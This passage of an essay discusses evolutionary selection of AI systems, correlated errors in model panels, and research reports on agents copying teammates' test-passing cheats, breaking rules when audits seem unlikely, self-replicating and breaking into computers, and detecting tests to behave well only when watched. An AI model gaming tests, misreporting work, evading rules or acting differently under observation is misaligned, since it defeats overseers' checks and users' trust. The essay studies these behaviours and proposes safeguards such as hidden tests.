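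Boudry's opponents, three scientists who warn about AI that can evolve, object that nobody centrally controls how AI systems are selected. Users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify publicly available models. A developer may select for docility while a social media platform selects for engagement. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even with many breeders, and that their different aims make it less likely that one type of AI will take over, just as dog owners have bred dogs for many different purposes.

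This seems right about deliberate choices, but people can also select for traits they don't want. Boudry describes today's assistants as helpful and obedient to the point of sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant stays close to its user's opinion, which resembles the conformity in Innocenti and Rozzi's model, with one person's belief as the anchor. Users who keep whichever assistant they find most agreeable would favour this trait, even if none of them wanted less accurate answers.

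*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure.

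They also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and that a ban on self-replicating agents is probably justified, but expects a continuing contest between such AI and defenders, as with computer viruses.

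AI systems that copy themselves would grow in number by compounding, as wealth does in the market model, because each copy could make more copies. But their growth would depend on finding computing power and avoiding deletion, so selection would favour accurate beliefs only where those beliefs helped them do this.

Governments could also influence what selection favours by restricting which systems may copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell when a system can evolve enough to justify such controls. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks. This assessment would examine the model and the whole system around it.

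## What each outcome would mean for groups of AI systems

People often rely on several AI systems at once. They put the same question to a few models and take the majority answer, use a panel of models to judge another model's work, or give a large task to a team of agents. How far they can trust the result depends partly on the mix of Bayesian and conformist learners that selection has left in the group.

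### If conformists spread

Systems that lean on one another's answers make correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose n systems estimate the same quantity, each error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent systems would have variance s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

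m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 systems and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with 101 systems that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. With probability 0.3 they all copy a single answer, and otherwise they answer independently, so any two have a correlation of 0.3. The majority is right 70% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, which makes 91% overall. A majority of three independent systems would be right only 78% of the time. But if all 101 agree, they have almost certainly copied, and their answer is right only 70% of the time. A user has more reason to trust the majority in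 a split vote, because a split shows that the systems answered independently.

### Errors that models already share

Models make many of the same mistakes even when they answer separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

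Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas models with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect in models that judge which of two responses is better.

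| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Larger panels don't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes by this kind of measure. Cleverer ways of counting votes don't solve it either, since the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

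A majority vote can do worse than the best member of the group. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting also can't help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. That estimate rests on only 17 problems.

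Forecasts show the same pattern, though the figures are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions, which would make them equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so their errors can correlate without a shared misconception. Two forecasters who always said 50%, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found an exception to the pattern, a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini.

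The models in these studies did not see one another's answers, so their correlations come from things like similar training data and tempting wrong options. Conformity would add to these correlations. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions for twelve rounds. By the end, the three copies together were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered their answers for just as long without communicating.

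### How cheating spread through teams of agents

Agents that work together can also pick up one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The study included 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

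When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw cheating code marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

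Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, which would exaggerate that contrast. Vaid therefore also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats, which give stronger evidence.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

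Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Those agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test.

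The habit of cheating carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

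Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied an accepted one. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% instead of 30%. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team first.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The ranking of models may also differ elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. They also found that reviewing code reduced cheating but led reviewers to reject some genuine solutions.

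Real incidents are harder to interpret than these experiments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in one swarm probably wouldn't have found a message board that shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid gave the same model different records, and so could separate their influence from the model's prior inclinations.

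### Did the agents conform, or infer what was permitted?

Vaid compares the result to human conformity, but the agents were not copying the majority. When the record showed one cheater among six teammates, without labels or warnings, 61 of 80 agents cheated, even though the other five teammates had not.

Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents with no teammate to imitate cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that passing code would be accepted. Agents in teams with an empty record, who were not told this, cheated in 4 of 68.

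But the record also showed agents a method. When the labels were removed and the sentence about acceptance was kept, 74 of 84 agents still copied, down from 81. Seeing six teammates fail without cheating raised cheating from zero to 14%. This looks more like copying success than copying the majority.

Some models seem to infer which rules matter from what happens to others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under a regulation that favoured expensive certified suppliers. When the fine was small and audits were unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. This rose to 92% when it was also told that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit reliably lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models.

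When a checker accepts a cheat, a Bayesian learner could reasonably treat that as evidence about what the checker lets through. It is much weaker evidence about what the user wants, especially when the instructions forbid the cheat. Adding honest agents to a team would help if its members followed the majority, but if they copy whatever passes, the person running the team has to improve the checker.

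### If accurate Bayesians spread

Forecasts would improve if selection left mainly accurate Bayesians. These systems might also nearly always agree, since two Bayesians with the same prior and data give the same forecast. A low effective number of independent forecasts matters less when the shared forecast is about as good as the evidence allows.

A system that forecasts well can still have bad aims. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier overall. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule to use a certified supplier when the prompt mentioned no penalty. When the prompt said that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, breaking the rule had a lower expected cost, and compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when audits were likely and the fine was $7,200. The model apparently used the evidence about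 enforcement sensibly, but to save money rather than to obey the rule. A more accurate forecaster with the same priorities would be better at predicting when a violation would go unpunished.

The same skill could help a system tell a test from real use. Suppose a system assigns a 10% probability to being in a test, then detects a detail that is 20 times as common in tests as in real use. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 69%. If the system follows rules only when it expects a test, better inference makes its test results less informative about its behaviour elsewhere. A developer who selects on those results can't distinguish this system from one that always follows the rules. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary-looking office chat to reduce this problem.

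### If one type takes over

Exact copying can very quickly replace a varied population with a single type, whichever type it is. The uniform population may perform well while conditions stay the same. After a change, somebody has to build or retrain a system to suit the new conditions, whereas a varied population may already contain one.

Conformity can make a change harder still. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told agents what the rest of their group thought and asked which of two opinions they supported. On one question about gender, a group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B normally settled on one side. The group switched when the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the other side, and it did not switch back after the 35 left. On a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy,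 even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

More than 60% of the roughly 100 opinion pairs tested on this model fell in the range where a group could get stuck. The simulations introduced no new evidence, so they don't show how quickly a group would give up a mistaken position after seeing the facts.

### Scoring systems alone or by what they add

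Developers can influence which of these outcomes they get. For example, selecting systems by their logarithmic scores tends to favour learners that are close to Bayesian.

Logarithmic scoring requires questions with reliably known answers. Suppose one forecaster rightly gives an event a 99.9% chance and another gives it 90%. The first scores 0.10 higher than the second when the answer key is right, but 4.6 lower when the key is wrong. If more than about 2% of the key is wrong, the worse forecaster scores higher.

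Scoring each system separately also gives no reward for being different. An alternative is to credit each system with the group's score with it minus the group's score without it. Suppose nine copies of a system always make the same error, with a variance of 1. Adding a tenth copy would leave the variance of the group's equally weighted average at 1, while adding a weaker system with independent errors of variance 1.5 would cut it to 0.825.

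Li, Yu and Li provide some evidence that this matters in practice. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The swaps raised their measure of effective panel size by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains in accuracy were small, and finding the swaps required knowing the right answers.

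Under this kind of credit, each of the ten copies would earn nothing because the other nine make it redundant, so a developer who retired every system with no credit would delete them all. Systems may also earn more credit by reporting forecasts more extreme than their own estimates. If the group's forecast is the average of two reports and the other system reports 60%, a system that estimates 80% earns the most expected credit by reporting 100%. A developer could remove this incentive by letting systems replace the group's forecast one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in log score. A system that moves only once then does best by entering its own estimate, but later systems have to see the earlier forecasts.

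### Collecting answers before discussion

If every system answers before it sees the others' answers, their evidence stays separate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that a simple vote on such answers produced most of the gain that people usually credit to debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent averaged 62.0% across seven tests, a vote among five agents 72.4%, and the best form of debate 69.9%.

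Choi and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that debate doesn't change an agent's expected confidence in the right answer. A peer's answer can raise or lower that confidence, but the changes average out to zero, as they do with the imagined coin toss in Falck and colleagues' test.

Real debate can help. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that it raised accuracy on logic puzzles, especially when strong reasoners took part. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate beat voting when the starting answers were varied and agents stated well-calibrated confidence. Keeping systems apart permanently would give up these gains, and would be impossible where agents must build on one another's work. Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of debate added about one percentage point to accuracy in two of three models, compared with voting on the first answers. But debate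 also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the agents reconsidered alone. Recording the first answers before debate begins takes almost no effort and lets a user see whether the agents already agreed.

### Keeping some lineages apart

A developer can also keep several lineages of systems that don't share training data or a record of accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would have lasting effects. If it did, separate lineages would limit how far the damage could spread.

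Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent enough. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open one. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so the extra independence didn't make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

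A spare lineage can be useful even without a vote. Suppose one system always gives an event a 75% chance, a spare always gives it 25%, and the true chance falls from 75% to 25%. If the developer runs both on every question, the spare's score, counted from the change, will typically be 1,000 times the other system's after about 13 questions. Testing the spare on only one question in a hundred would use far less computing power, but the same lead would take about 1,300 questions to appear.
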